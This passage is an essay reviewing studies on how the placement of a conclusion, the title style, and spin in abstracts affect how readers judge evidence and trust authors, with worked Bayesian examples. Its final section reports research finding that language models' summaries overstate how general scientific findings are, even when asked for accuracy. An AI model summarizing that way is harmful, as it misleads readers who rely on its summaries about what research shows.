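Referees rated an identical method almost two points higher when it led to results they agreed with. Referees who saw no results gave ratings in between, but these did not differ reliably from the other groups' ratings, so we can't tell whether agreement raised the scores, disagreement lowered them, or both. The pattern was clearer in ratings of the paper's scientific contribution. Referees who saw no results rated it about as highly as those who saw results they agreed with, and much higher than those who saw results they disagreed with.

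The last column is based on an accidental typing error in the paper, which described the experimenters as dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Most referees who disliked the results noticed the error, while most who liked them did not. It can be reasonable to check a surprising result more closely, but every version of the paper contained the same error.

Referees who saw no results missed the error almost two-thirds of the time. Each group had only 12 to 14 people, and the referees without results had one fewer clue, because the results table showed 12 children. But if the pattern is real, disagreement made people careful. Holding back a conclusion might then make ratings fairer but also make opponents less likely to read closely enough to find mistakes. A researcher who wants to know whether an argument is sound might do well to show opponents the conclusion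 first.

The two mixed-results groups saw equally ambiguous data and differed only in the author's interpretation they read, but none of their ratings reliably differed. The referees seem to have judged the paper by its data and paid little attention to the author's verdict. If expert readers generally do this, a writer gains little by withholding the verdict while showing them a graph they can infer it from. A fair test of results-blind judgment has to hide the data too.

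Hiding the results also doesn't make people good at judging methods. Mahoney's referees expected to agree closely about the method, predicting 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Their actual agreement was 0.03, which is almost none.

A larger experiment had less to do with prior belief. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarizes a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopedics journals read one of two versions of a paper. The versions were identical except that one reported a difference as its main finding and the other reported no difference. Reviewers of the no-difference version found more errors, gave the method lower scores and were less likely to recommend publication. They may have preferred positive findings regardless of what they had believed beforehand. Still, the trial confirms that a paper's result can change how experts rate its method.

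Celniker (2022) applied the idea to politics in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, whose title gives the conclusion. Blinding reveals the bias because ratings made without seeing the result provide a baseline for ratings made after seeing it.

Some journals accept registered reports, in which researchers submit their plan for review before they collect any data, so the reviewers can't know the result. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) analyzes an early prototype of this format. We can't use registered reports to measure how much hiding results changes reviewers' judgment, because researchers may submit different kinds of studies this way, and reviewers can ask for a better method before the work begins.

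All these procedures require people to judge the method before they see the result. An ordinary reader of an evidence-first article may instead skim the method, reach the conclusion, and only then decide what they think of the method. To get the benefit of blinding, a writer would have to make readers stop and judge the method before seeing the result. The housemate could ask, "If I read the meter on two nights and unplugged the freezer on the second, would you trust the answer?" Someone who replies that two nights are too few has made a fair criticism before knowing whether they will have to give up the freezer.

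### Asking readers to predict the result

Guessing a study's result before reading about it may not help readers judge the result fairly. In Masnick and Zimmerman's *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, 94 people predicted what a study would find and then read a report of it. When the report confirmed their belief, they rated the method higher and found the results more obvious, important and interesting.

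The experiment did not compare these people with others who made no prediction, so we don't know whether predicting increased or reduced the bias. In Deans-Browne and Singmann's second experiment, half the participants stated their beliefs before rating the arguments and half afterwards, and the order did not seem to affect the ratings. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to measure updating by asking about beliefs beforehand. But the participants already knew the claims, such as that abortion should be legal, whereas asking people about an unfamiliar conclusion would reveal it to them before they read the argument.

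The finding about obviousness is also relevant to readers who called Wei Dai's theory of offense obvious in retrospect. Some may have already believed something like it, while others may have shown hindsight bias, the tendency to feel after learning an answer that one knew it all along. Having readers write down a prediction before they see the answer would help distinguish the two groups, since someone who had guessed that offense is about people's feelings could hardly claim later to have expected it to be about status.

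## How an improbable claim changes trust in its author

A reader who finds a conclusion hard to believe may think less of both the evidence and the author. When a stranger's post opens with a claim that sounds wrong, the reader may find the claim slightly more likely than before, because the author might know something the reader doesn't. But the reader may also trust the author less, because people who don't know what they are talking about make such claims too. The reader has to judge the claim and the author together, and the order of the text can affect both judgments.

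### Revising belief and trust together

A reader might give a claim a 5% probability and think there is a 60% chance that its author is reliable. A reliable author would have a 90% chance of asserting the claim if it is true and a 5% chance if it is false. An unreliable author would have a 50% chance of asserting it either way, so their assertion would be no evidence about whether the claim is true.

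There are four possible situations. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply the probability of each one by the chance that the author would assert the claim in it:

| Author | Claim | Probability beforehand | Chance of asserting the claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | True | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.0270 |
| Reliable | False | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.0285 |
| Unreliable | True | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0100 |
| Unreliable | False | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.1900 |

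The products add up to 0.2555. The two rows in which the claim is true contribute 0.037 of this, so the reader's belief in the claim rises to about 14%. The two rows with a reliable author contribute 0.0555, so trust in the author falls to about 22%.

Next comes the argument. Suppose the reader would find it sound with probability 0.8 if the author is reliable and 0.3 if not, and does find it sound. A real argument would usually support the claim directly too, but here it affects only trust, which keeps the example simple. The table shows what happens in each order:

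| | Claim first | Argument first |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Belief 5%, trust 60% | Belief 5%, trust 60% |
| After the first part | Belief 14%, trust 22% | Belief 5%, trust 80% |
| After both parts | Belief 24%, trust 43% | Belief 24%, trust 43% |

An ideal reader reaches the same final belief whether the conclusion comes first or last. After hearing the claim, this reader would give it a 49% chance of being true if they knew the author was reliable and 5% if they knew the author was not. Their actual belief is an average of those two figures, weighted by how likely they think the author is to be reliable. When a sound argument restores some of their trust in the author, their belief in the claim rises too.

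But online readers can leave before the end. If this reader stops when trust in the author falls below 30%, they read only the title of the claim-first version and are left with a 14% belief in the claim. In the argument-first version, their trust never drops below 43%, so they read everything and finish with a 24% belief. Order affects an ideal reader's final belief only because the reader may stop early. A concept-first opening might also protect trust, if readers who find the concept useful take it as a sign that the author is reliable.

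It can be reasonable to stop reading after the claim. At that point, the reader should expect only a 41% chance of finding the argument sound. Their belief would rise to 24% if they found it sound and fall to 8% if they didn't. Weighted by those chances, the average is the 14% they already had, so they can't expect the argument to shift their belief up or down on average, and they may have fifty other posts to read. But when readers stop, authors with good arguments lose out, as do the readers who would have learned something from them.

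Other readers would keep reading after seeing the same title. With these figures, trust in the author falls below 30% only for readers who initially gave the claim less than about an 11% chance of being true. A reader who started with 90% trust in the author would still have 62% after hearing the claim, and would already give the claim a 32% chance of being true. This fits the LessWrong commenter's view that Wei Dai's reputation would make readers less likely to mistake his argument for a cruder one. An unknown writer has more reason to put the argument first.

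These results depend heavily on assuming that an unreliable author would assert the claim half the time. That fits a yes-or-no question that an unreliable author answers by guessing, but authors usually choose their own subjects, and few unreliable ones would happen to pick any particular odd claim. If the chance were 0.05 instead of 0.5, hearing the claim would *raise* trust to 74% and belief to 37%. Trust falls only when the reader thinks an unreliable author is more likely than a reliable one to make the claim. That is plausible for a claim that resembles a familiar bad argument, but less so for one that nobody has made before.

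### When order matters to readers who finish

The example adapts a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares their model with one by the philosopher Erik Olsson. In Bovens and Hartmann's basic model, a reliable source is never wrong. With the same starting figures as in the example, the claim would raise belief to 17% and cut trust to 13%. Trust falls further than in the example because a reliable source would make the claim only if it were true, which the reader thinks is unlikely.

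Olsson's model also allows for sources that are worse than random. If a reader thinks an author gets such questions wrong 70% of the time, the author's assertion should lower the reader's belief in the claim from 5% to about 2%.

Merdes and colleagues also distinguish between "global" and "local" updating. A global reader keeps track of how belief and trust depend on each other, as the ideal reader did above. A local reader remembers only the current level of each and treats them as independent from then on.

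In the example, a local reader who sees the claim first also goes to 14% belief and 22% trust. The argument then raises trust to 43%, but belief stays at 14% because this reader doesn't reassess the claim in light of the higher trust. A local reader who sees the argument first has 80% trust when they reach the claim and ends at 24% belief. The order changes the final belief by about nine percentage points, even though neither reader stops early.

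Merdes and colleagues find it hard to see this as rational, but they think local updating is largely unavoidable for real people, who can't foresee what a source will say next and don't remember everything it has said. A writer who states the claim first might reduce the problem by repeating it after the argument, which would give readers a chance to reconsider it.

In *Distrust in experts and the origins of disagreement*, Cheng and Hsiaw (2022) describe another mistake that makes order matter. They propose that people double-dip when they assess an expert's credibility, using beliefs they have already updated instead of the ones they started with. For instance, a reader might cut their trust in an author to 22% because a claim sounds wrong, then use that lower figure to decide how far the same claim should move them. Their belief in the claim would rise to only 7%, half of what it should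 be. In a working-paper version, Hsiaw and Cheng argue that first impressions of experts therefore have a lasting influence on what people believe about the subject.

Judging sources by how plausible their claims sound may not make people much more accurate. Merdes and colleagues simulated agents who received ten reports from one source and revised both their belief and their trust after each. When these agents began with no idea whether the claim was true, they were about as accurate as agents who kept their trust fixed at 66%. None of the agents did well with a source that was usually wrong, because they started out mildly trusting it and so took its consistency as a sign of reliability.

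The alternative is to check how often a source's past predictions came true. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compares this strategy with others in simulations. Readers rarely have such a record for a new author.

### Do people trust authors less after improbable claims?

In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), Collins, Hahn and colleagues asked 131 people to rate how reliable someone was before and after learning what that person had said. In one item, a nurse recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking Valium for a severe cough. On a scale from 0 to 10, unexpected claims lowered perceived reliability by about 1.1 points, and expected claims raised it by about 0.5. In a repeat with 79 people, expected claims raised it by a similar amount, but unexpected claims lowered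 it by only 0.2 points, which could have been chance.

A third experiment, with 416 people, is a little more like reading an article, because one statement followed another. In one of several scenarios, Michael made an expected or unexpected claim about coughs, and later said that a new medicine, Fluentem, could prevent heart attacks and strokes. Across the scenarios, people rated the later claim as more convincing if the earlier one had been expected (d = 0.38). Nobody had asked them about reliability, so they seem to have revised their trust without prompting.

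This supports the idea that an improbable title makes readers more doubtful of what follows. But in the experiment, the improbable claim was followed by another bare assertion, which people could judge only by how much they trusted Michael. Readers can check much of a research argument, so losing trust in the author should matter less there, if they keep reading.

Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, used figures close to those in the worked example. They told 100 people that the chance of a UK stock market crash within six months had historically been 5%. People rated economists' reliability at 0.64 on average, where 1 is completely reliable, but they put the chance of a crash at 29%, well above the historical 5%. When one economist predicted a crash, people thought a crash more likely and the economist less reliable, as in the model.

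Two more economists then made the same prediction. Trust in the economists recovered to 0.62, and the average estimated chance of a crash reached 65%. When people learned that all three had attended the same school, which had a reputation for sloppy teaching, the estimate fell to 32% and trust to 0.34. An author with an improbable conclusion might therefore keep more readers by saying early who else has reached it independently. However, this was a single scenario, and the economists gave no reasons for their predictions.

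Disagreement can also outweigh an author's qualifications. In research described by UCI School of Social Ecology, whether an expert agreed with people about abortion affected their trust more than twice as much as the expert's credentials did. People trusted a mechanical engineer who shared their view as much as a medical doctor whose view they didn't know. The model would justify a much smaller effect, since someone's position on abortion reveals little about how well they understand medicine.

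These experiments support one step of the argument for holding a claim back, which is that an improbable claim can reduce trust in its author. None of them compared claim-first with concept-first texts.

### How extreme a claim can be

Social judgment theory, which Muzafer Sherif, Carl Hovland and other psychologists developed around 1960, offers a different explanation of why extreme claims fail. It divides positions on an issue into those a person accepts, those they have no firm view about, and those they find objectionable, called the latitude of rejection. A message in the latitude of rejection tends to persuade people little, and they often see it as more extreme than it is. People who care strongly about an issue usually reject a wider range of positions.

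In the joint model, by contrast, the reader understands the claim correctly and even moves slightly towards it. Which account is right would matter for Wei Dai's post. A reader who has only lost some trust in him can regain it on seeing a good argument, but one who has misread the title as an attack on all safety research will judge whether his argument supports a conclusion he never drew.

Under both accounts, a more credible author can make a more improbable claim and still persuade readers. In a 1966 experiment, Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko gave students versions of an essay that recommended different amounts of sleep, from eight hours a night down to none. Some students thought a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist had written the essay, and others thought a YMCA director had. The physiologist changed opinions most when recommending one hour, and the director when recommending three.

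Three hours of sleep is already a strange recommendation, so even a fairly ordinary author could make quite an improbable claim and still persuade readers. But the students had the whole essay and were taking part in an experiment, so they were unlikely to stop reading at the first odd claim. The physiologist's extra influence also didn't benefit the students, because people need far more than an hour of sleep.

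### What an argument's position tells readers

Readers may also infer an argument's importance from its position. In three studies, Igou and Bless (2003, *Inferring the importance of arguments*) found that arguments had the most influence where people expected the most important ones to be. According to Linne, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2022, *Sequential information processing in persuasion*), people expect the most important argument at the start of a one-sided message and at the end of a two-sided one. This effect of position disappeared when researchers undermined the expectation, for example by saying that the order was random.

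An evidence-first writer who opens with a minor point may therefore lose some of the reader's trust. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) describes research by Harris, Corner and Hahn on the "faint praise effect", in which weak evidence for something makes people believe it less. If a letter of reference mentions only that a candidate has great taste in ties, readers may conclude that there was nothing better to report. Readers of an article could reason the same way about a weak opening argument. In the worked example, an argument that the reader found unsound would cut their trust from 60% to 30% before they reached the claim.

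A strong opening argument can improve an author's standing. In one experiment that Linne and colleagues describe, people read a strong or weak argument for an infrastructure project, then learned that its source had some experience in traffic planning. Those who had read the strong argument took this to mean the source was highly expert, while those who had read the weak one saw only moderate expertise. This supports the model's assumption that people infer an author's reliability from the quality of the argument.

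Knowing the source of an argument can also affect how people judge it. In another experiment, people found moderately strong arguments more convincing if they first learned that the arguments came from a majority rather than a minority. The difference disappeared when they learned the source after reading the arguments.

Linne and colleagues bring such findings together in a framework of sequential processing. They propose that people interpret later information in light of what came earlier, and are slow to revise their first inferences. Whatever people think when they stop reading becomes their final judgment, as it did for the reader who left at 14%. They also predict that a later argument will have extra influence if it conflicts too sharply with the first to fit the same interpretation (a contrast effect).

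Their own experiment gives this only weak support. In it, 206 participants each read four arguments about abolishing cash and then rated the idea from 1 to 7. When one argument against it came first and three in favor followed, participants rated the idea higher if the strongest favorable argument came second (4.43) than if it came last (3.83). When the first argument was in favor and the other three were against, the order made little difference (4.02 and 4.14). The predicted pattern explained only about 2% of the variation in attitudes.

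The side people read first has more influence in some studies and less in others. *Verbal Ability, Argument Order, and Attitude Formation* (2016) cites a 1924 study in which the first side had more influence and a 1950 study in which the second did, at least when both sides were strong. In the paper's own experiment, 32 students read four arguments for and four against compulsory voting, and the same for genetic engineering. Students with lower verbal ability were swayed more by the side they read last, while the order made no difference to those with higher ability.

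The sample was very small, and the experiment changed which side came first, not when readers learned the author's conclusion. But we would expect this result if less able readers struggle to combine new arguments with earlier ones. Writers may have less reason to worry about the order of the evidence when they address specialists than when they address the public.

### Where to concede a point

Authors can also earn trust by admitting what the other side gets right. *People on opposite sides* (Young, 2021) reports that two-sided messages can encourage people who hold moral attitudes to consider opposing views, even though such attitudes are especially hard to change. On topics other than advertising, two-sided messages are generally more credible and persuasive than one-sided ones if they answer the objections they raise, but tend to be less persuasive if they don't. Readers may be right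 to be less persuaded, because an objection the author can't answer is often a good reason to doubt the conclusion.

The joint model suggests making the concession early when the claim is improbable. Suppose a reliable author is twice as likely as an unreliable one to open by admitting a real weakness in the argument. That admission would raise trust from 60% to 75%. The claim would then cut trust to 36% instead of 22%, so the reader who stops reading when trust falls to 30% would continue. If the concession came in the last paragraph, that reader would stop before reaching it.

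According to Igou and Bless, a text that discusses both sides leads readers to expect the most important point at the end, so they may give a closing concession more weight than the author intended. If a message about the freezer ends by admitting that two nights of readings are not many, the housemate may take this as the main point. That would be fair, since it is the biggest weakness in the argument. Ending instead on the possibility that someone misread the meter by a tenth of a unit would make a trivial problem look serious.

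## Titles, abstracts and summaries of research

Editors of scientific journals have long argued about whether a paper's title should state its result. A declarative title states the finding, as in "Anticox reduces pain in Green's syndrome". A descriptive title names only the subject or method, as in "Anticox versus placebo in Green's syndrome". Many journals prohibit declarative titles, while a few encourage or require them. Raemon and Wei Dai disagreed about a similar question, and medical researchers have tested it in a randomized trial.

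### The editors' dispute

*Do declarative titles affect readers’ perceptions of research findings?* (Wager, Altman and colleagues, 2016) collects the arguments on both sides. Jeff Aronson wrote in a medical journal in 2010 that declarative titles mislead at best, and at worst "enshrine a falsehood as a permanent truth". Neville Goodman examined clinical trial reports whose titles used verbs such as "prevents" or "reduces", and judged many of the titles over-optimistic. In 8 of the 24 reports that used "prevent", the treatment had made a disease less common without preventing it completely.

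Richard Smith, as editor of *The BMJ*, favored titles that state the conclusion. He admired the tabloid headline "Freddie Starr ate my hamster" and thought people would have forgotten it long ago if it had been "Freddie Starr and my hamster: a personal account". Raemon made nearly the same argument about posts called "Musings on X". *ACP Journal Club*, which summarizes studies for doctors, put conclusions in its titles to help busy readers keep up with research.

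Wager and colleagues also had a psychological worry. A declarative title repeats the paper's conclusion, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman has argued that repetition makes people believe false statements because they confuse familiarity with truth. If so, a declarative title would raise belief whether or not the evidence was good. The forewarning experiments suggest the opposite for readers who already disagree. Wager and colleagues found two earlier studies of title style, but neither had measured the effect on readers.

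### A trial of declarative titles

The participants were 144 doctors and senior medical and dental students attending lectures on evidence-based medicine or critical evaluation in the UK and Croatia. Each person read two abstracts about Anticox, an invented drug for an invented disease. The first described a study of ten patients with no comparison group, and had the same descriptive title for everyone. The second described a randomized, placebo-controlled trial with 48 patients. Half the participants saw it with a descriptive title and half with a declarative one. After each abstract, participants marked a 100-millimeter line to show how strongly they agreed that Anticox was an effective treatment for pain.

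The first abstract provided a baseline, since some people are more skeptical than others about any study. These were the average ratings:

| | Descriptive title | Declarative title |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-patient study (same title for everyone) | 34.4 | 40.6 |
| Randomized trial | 74.2 | 73.2 |
| Increase | 39.8 | 32.6 |

The increase was 7.2 points smaller in the declarative group, largely because that group happened to start 6.2 points higher. After Wager and colleagues adjusted for the different starting points, ratings were 2.4 points lower with the declarative title (95% interval −8.5 to 3.6). This difference is consistent with no effect, and there is no sign that the title persuaded people more than it should have.

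The interval also shows which effects the trial could have missed. Ratings had a standard deviation of about 19 points, so a conventionally small increase (d = 0.20) would be almost 4 points, just outside the interval. A fall as large as the average in the forewarning experiments (d = −0.38) would be about 7 points, inside it. The trial is therefore better evidence that declarative titles don't over-persuade than that they don't provoke resistance. But unlike Wei Dai's readers, who might already have opinions about the subject, participants had no reason to resist because the drug and disease were fictional.

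The two groups also differed less than their titles suggest. Everyone had just been asked whether Anticox was effective against pain, so people with the descriptive title already knew what claim was at issue. The abstract was short, so they soon reached its conclusion. Wager and colleagues add that some people may have skipped the second title after reading the first abstract, and that the lecture setting may have affected people's answers.

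Readers rated Anticox much higher after the randomized trial than after the ten-patient study, as they should. But nobody saw a declarative title on the ten-patient study, so we can't tell whether "Anticox reduces pain in Green's syndrome" would have made them overrate it. Such a title could do the most harm on weak studies. The descriptive title, like a curiosity headline, also introduced no concept.

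### When authors overstate the conclusion

Both of Wager's titles were fair to the trial. Many published papers contain spin, which means reporting a study so that a treatment looks more beneficial than the results show. Spin is most common when the results are disappointing. Among trials on myeloma, a blood cancer, 14 of the 22 without a statistically significant main result contained spin, compared with 9 of the 46 with one, according to *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*.

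Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested how spin affects expert readers. They took published abstracts of cancer trials with a nonsignificant main result and spin in the conclusion, and rewrote them without the spin. Each of 300 clinicians read one abstract in one version and answered questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the averages:

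| | With spin | Without spin |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the treatment | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Rigor of the trial | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Interest in reading the full article | 5.1 | 4.3 |

Clinicians who read the spun abstracts thought the trial was worse but the treatment was better. As in the death penalty experiments, people criticized a study and still moved towards its conclusion. Spin also made the clinicians more interested in the full article, so an author who only wants readers has a reason to exaggerate.

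However, the abstracts differed in more than their conclusions. Spin could include leaving out some of the main results or reporting only the favorable secondary ones. Clinicians who saw only favorable numbers had different evidence, so it isn't surprising that they drew a different conclusion.

In *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues (2017) took five abstracts of psychiatry trials, added the main results where they were missing, and varied only the conclusion. The 567 Japanese primary care doctors rated the treatment's benefit almost the same whether the conclusion was overstated (4.1) or accurate (4.2). The confidence interval rules out anything more than a very small increase in perceived benefit from overstatement. Doctors rated the overstated conclusions as less valid (3.9 against 4.8), and more than 60% said they had relied mainly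 on the results section.

Some of the overstatements were mild. For example, one conclusion was that exercise did not relieve hot flushes but might slightly improve sleep. Only about 11% of the invited doctors visited the study's website, and those who did were probably keen readers of research. Still, the contrast with the cancer abstracts suggests that an overconfident conclusion does less harm when readers can see the main results beside it, which they can't if they see only the title.

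Smaller wording changes may not matter much either. In *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature*, Millar and Budgell added phrases such as "carefully designed" and "convincing evidence" to abstracts about spinal care. By January 2025, 36 chiropractic students had rated the abstracts. The phrases made no significant difference to ratings of rigor, novelty, the researchers' competence or the likelihood of using the findings. With so few students, the trial could have missed a modest effect.

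Professional training doesn't always protect readers from spin. In *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?*, Khanpara and Prakash (2021) gave physiotherapists either an original abstract that contained spin or a version rewritten without it. Those who read the original were moderately more confident in the treatment than those who read the rewritten version, and most of them failed to spot the spin.

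### When more agreement is closer to the truth

In *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation*, Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022) put spin in the title as well. They invented a trial comparing two drugs for back pain. The plain title was "Naranex vs Bulofil for patients with chronic low back pain", and the spun one began "Naranex improved patient's condition compared with Bulofil". The spun versions also emphasized favorable subgroups and had a more enthusiastic conclusion.

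The researchers separately varied whether the main result fell just inside or just outside the usual threshold for statistical significance, a p-value of 0.05. The average advantage of Naranex was the same in every version. In all, 297 people, mostly health students in France, rated their agreement that Naranex was better, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). These are the median ratings:

| | Plain version | Spun version |
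|---|---|---|
| Not significant (p = 0.06) | 1 | 6 |
| Significant (p = 0.04) | 7 | 7 |

Spin had a very large effect on ratings when the result was not significant. When the result was significant, the plain version already received the highest possible rating, so spin could not raise it. Because the title, results and conclusion all changed together, we can't say how much the title contributed.

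The two p-values represent almost the same strength of evidence, so it doesn't follow that the readers who answered 6 were misled and those who answered 1 were right. By a standard calculation, the likelihood ratio against no difference between the drugs is at most about 6:1 for the first p-value and 8:1 for the second. A reader who started at even odds should end up at most about 85% confident that the drugs differ in the first case and 89% in the second. Readers of the plain versions instead went from complete disagreement to complete agreement.

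They may have taken "no statistically significant difference" to mean that the drugs worked equally well, although some may have thought the question asked what the trial had proved. The spun abstract's readers arguably ended up closer to the right belief, partly because selective evidence persuaded them when it should not have. So even an accurate statement of a null result can mislead readers if it doesn't explain how uncertain the result is. "We found that Naranex probably works a little better, but we can't rule out no difference" would be a better opening claim than either version's title.

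### Experts may be harsher without being much fairer

Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019), in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, reanalyzed the Japanese trial to see which doctors had noticed the overstatements. Doctors who had led clinical research did better, but they also gave more low ratings to accurate conclusions. Their counts work out as follows:

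| Share rating the conclusion below 5 out of 10 | Had led research | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated conclusion | 67% | 49% |
| Accurate conclusion | 50% | 40% |
| Gap | 17 points | 9 points |

The gap is the better measure of how well each group distinguished good conclusions from bad ones. It was larger for the researchers, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The evidence is clearer that researchers were harsher on everything, much as belief bias seems to make people harsher on all arguments for conclusions they doubt. An author can expect expert readers to catch an exaggerated claim, but shouldn't assume that a careful one will satisfy them.

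Admitting weaknesses in an abstract may not change experts' confidence in the results much. *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* describes a trial in which 150 people read an abstract with a section on limitations and 150 read one without it. Average confidence in the results was 4.4 out of 10 with the section and 4.6 without it, which is not a reliable difference.

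### Separating an early claim from an exaggerated one

People who dislike declarative titles often object to two things at once. One is that the title states the conclusion too early, and the other is that it states the conclusion too strongly. The housemate could say any of these:

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | "The old freezer probably adds to our bill. Here are two nights of readings..." | "...so the old freezer probably adds to our bill." |
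| Exaggerated | "The old freezer is why our bill is so high. Here are two nights of readings..." | "...so the old freezer is why our bill is so high." |

Wager and colleagues tested an accurate claim placed early, while Shinohara and colleagues compared accurate and exaggerated claims placed at the end. An experiment that tested both kinds of claim in both positions could show whether an exaggerated claim misleads readers more when it comes first, before they have seen anything to check it against. That is plausible, because in the news headline experiments a misleading headline skewed what people inferred from an opinion piece they had read in full. So far, the trials of spin give more reason to avoid exaggeration than to avoid stating the conclusion early.

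### Readers can rearrange an abstract

Most medical abstracts present the evidence before the conclusion. Haynes and colleagues proposed the structured abstract in 1987, with headings for the objective, methods, results and conclusions, in that order, and major medical journals soon adopted it. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for reporting randomized trials, still recommends a structured summary.

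The headings also make it easy to skip ahead. When Shinohara and colleagues asked their 567 doctors which section they read first, 42% said the conclusion, 38% the background, 11% the results and 9% the methods. The largest group therefore read the conclusion before the evidence, even when the abstract put the evidence first. Online readers who scroll to the end of a long post do the same, so putting the conclusion last delays it only for people who read in order.

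According to *Structure formats of randomised controlled trial abstracts*, many studies have suggested that structured abstracts are more informative than unstructured ones. This finding is about what abstracts contain, and doesn't show that readers understand them better or judge the evidence more accurately.

### What readers understand from summaries

Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, publishes each of its reviews with both a technical abstract and a plain-language summary for the public. *Do Cochrane summaries help student midwives understand the findings* describes a trial in which 813 midwifery students in the UK and Ireland read summaries of two reviews. One review had a clear result and the other an uncertain one. The students then tried to pick the statement that best described each review's main findings:

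| Correct answers | Abstract | Plain-language summary |
|---|---|---|
| Clear result | 59.6% | 64.2% |
| Uncertain result | 42.7% | 39.3% |

The differences between the formats were not statistically significant, and were much smaller than the difference between the reviews. Most students misunderstood the uncertain result in both formats, which is worrying for anyone writing about a subject where most conclusions are uncertain. A title has even less room to explain that the evidence leans one way but could easily be wrong.

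Many summaries don't give readers a conclusion. *Conclusiveness, linguistic characteristics and readability of Cochrane plain language summaries* reports that 80% of 4,360 summaries had no conclusive message. In some cases, the evidence itself was inconclusive. But a summary can still say clearly that we don't know whether a treatment works, and 53% gave either no concluding opinion about the treatment or an unclear one.

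Better organization seems to help comprehension. *Plain language summaries*, a systematic review, describes an experiment by Santesso and colleagues on a new format for Cochrane summaries. The new format had more structure and gave results in numbers as well as words. Its readers knew more about the findings and thought it was more accessible. Since the structure and the numbers changed together, we can't tell which helped.

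*Equivalent user experience and improved community augmented meta-analyses knowledge* (Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 2,041 German-speaking adults were given two summaries of psychological research. Some versions also explained community augmented meta-analyses, a kind of research review that other scientists can keep adding to. People who read the explanation answered more questions about such reviews correctly. So a short explanation can teach readers a concept, as a concept-first opening tries to do. The researchers didn't test whether learning the concept helped people judge the findings, or whether it mattered where the explanation appeared.

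Readers often say they want the main points first. *Facilitating evidence uptake* describes how researchers designed summaries for people who make public health decisions in German-speaking countries. Many of the people who tried an early version considered the key messages and their practical relevance the most important parts, so the researchers moved both to the front page, which would help readers decide quickly whether a document is relevant. This feedback is evidence of what readers prefer, but little evidence of how well they would understand the research or how much they would change their minds.

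### A policy brief that created opinions more than it changed them

Few trials of summaries measure belief before and after reading. Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues (2012), in *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?*, did so with 807 people, most of whom worked on nutrition or agriculture. They randomly assigned some to read a brief about whether farming programs improve children's nutrition. The brief summarized a review that found little or no effect but warned that the existing studies were too weak to settle the question. A control group read a brief on another subject.

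Beforehand, the researchers asked everyone about several programs that the brief covered, such as home gardens and bio-fortification (breeding crops to contain more nutrients), and some it didn't, such as breastfeeding and deworming. This let them measure prior beliefs without revealing what the brief would say. Opinions about the other programs did not reliably change, so the questions alone probably didn't cause the changes they found.

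The brief led more people to form an opinion. Compared with the control group, the share with a view on how strong the evidence was rose by 27 percentage points for bio-fortification and 17 for home gardens. People who formed an opinion after reading also ended closer to the review's cautious message than those who already had one. These are their average ratings of the evidence, on a four-step scale from weak to very strong:

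| | No opinion beforehand | Had an opinion beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Bio-fortification | 1.9 | 2.7 before, 2.4 after |
| Home gardens | 2.0 | 2.9 before, 2.6 after |

The brief had no reliable effect on average ratings in the main comparison with the control group. A separate analysis of each version of the brief suggested that ratings of the evidence for bio-fortification fell by about half a point. In a later journal article on the trial, *What is the impact of a policy brief?*, Masset, Gaarder and colleagues (2013) concluded that the brief had helped some readers form an opinion, but found no evidence that it had changed prior beliefs.

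People who worked in the field and still rated the evidence much higher than newcomers did may have updated too little. It can be reasonable for people with an opinion to change their views less, because they may know of other evidence, but the question was about the strength of that evidence, and the brief summarized a systematic review of it. Those with contrary beliefs were not more likely to discredit the brief, so open hostility doesn't explain the difference in ratings.

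About half the participants dropped out before the first follow-up survey, which makes all these results less certain. The dropout rate was similar in every group, but the people who stayed tended to know more about the subject and may have been more attached to their views.

The researchers also tested adding an opinion piece, attributed either to a named expert or to an unnamed researcher. Neither version changed beliefs reliably more than the basic brief, though the versions differed in how often readers took some action afterwards. The conclusion was in the same place in every version, so the trial doesn't show whether readers would have updated more if the conclusion had come first. The results do suggest testing newcomers and people with settled views separately.

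### When an AI system writes the summary

Someone who asks an AI system to summarize a paper may learn its conclusion before opening it. The summary can reduce a concept-first or evidence-first paper to a bare claim, and may make that claim broader than the original. A summary of the housemate's message might read "Old freezers increase electricity bills", although the housemate had tested only one freezer for two nights.

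*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Most of the models tended to make findings sound more general than the papers did, even when the instructions asked for accuracy. A model might, for example, change "the treatment was effective in this study" to "the treatment is effective". The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for summaries written by people. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so these figures may not describe the summaries people read now.

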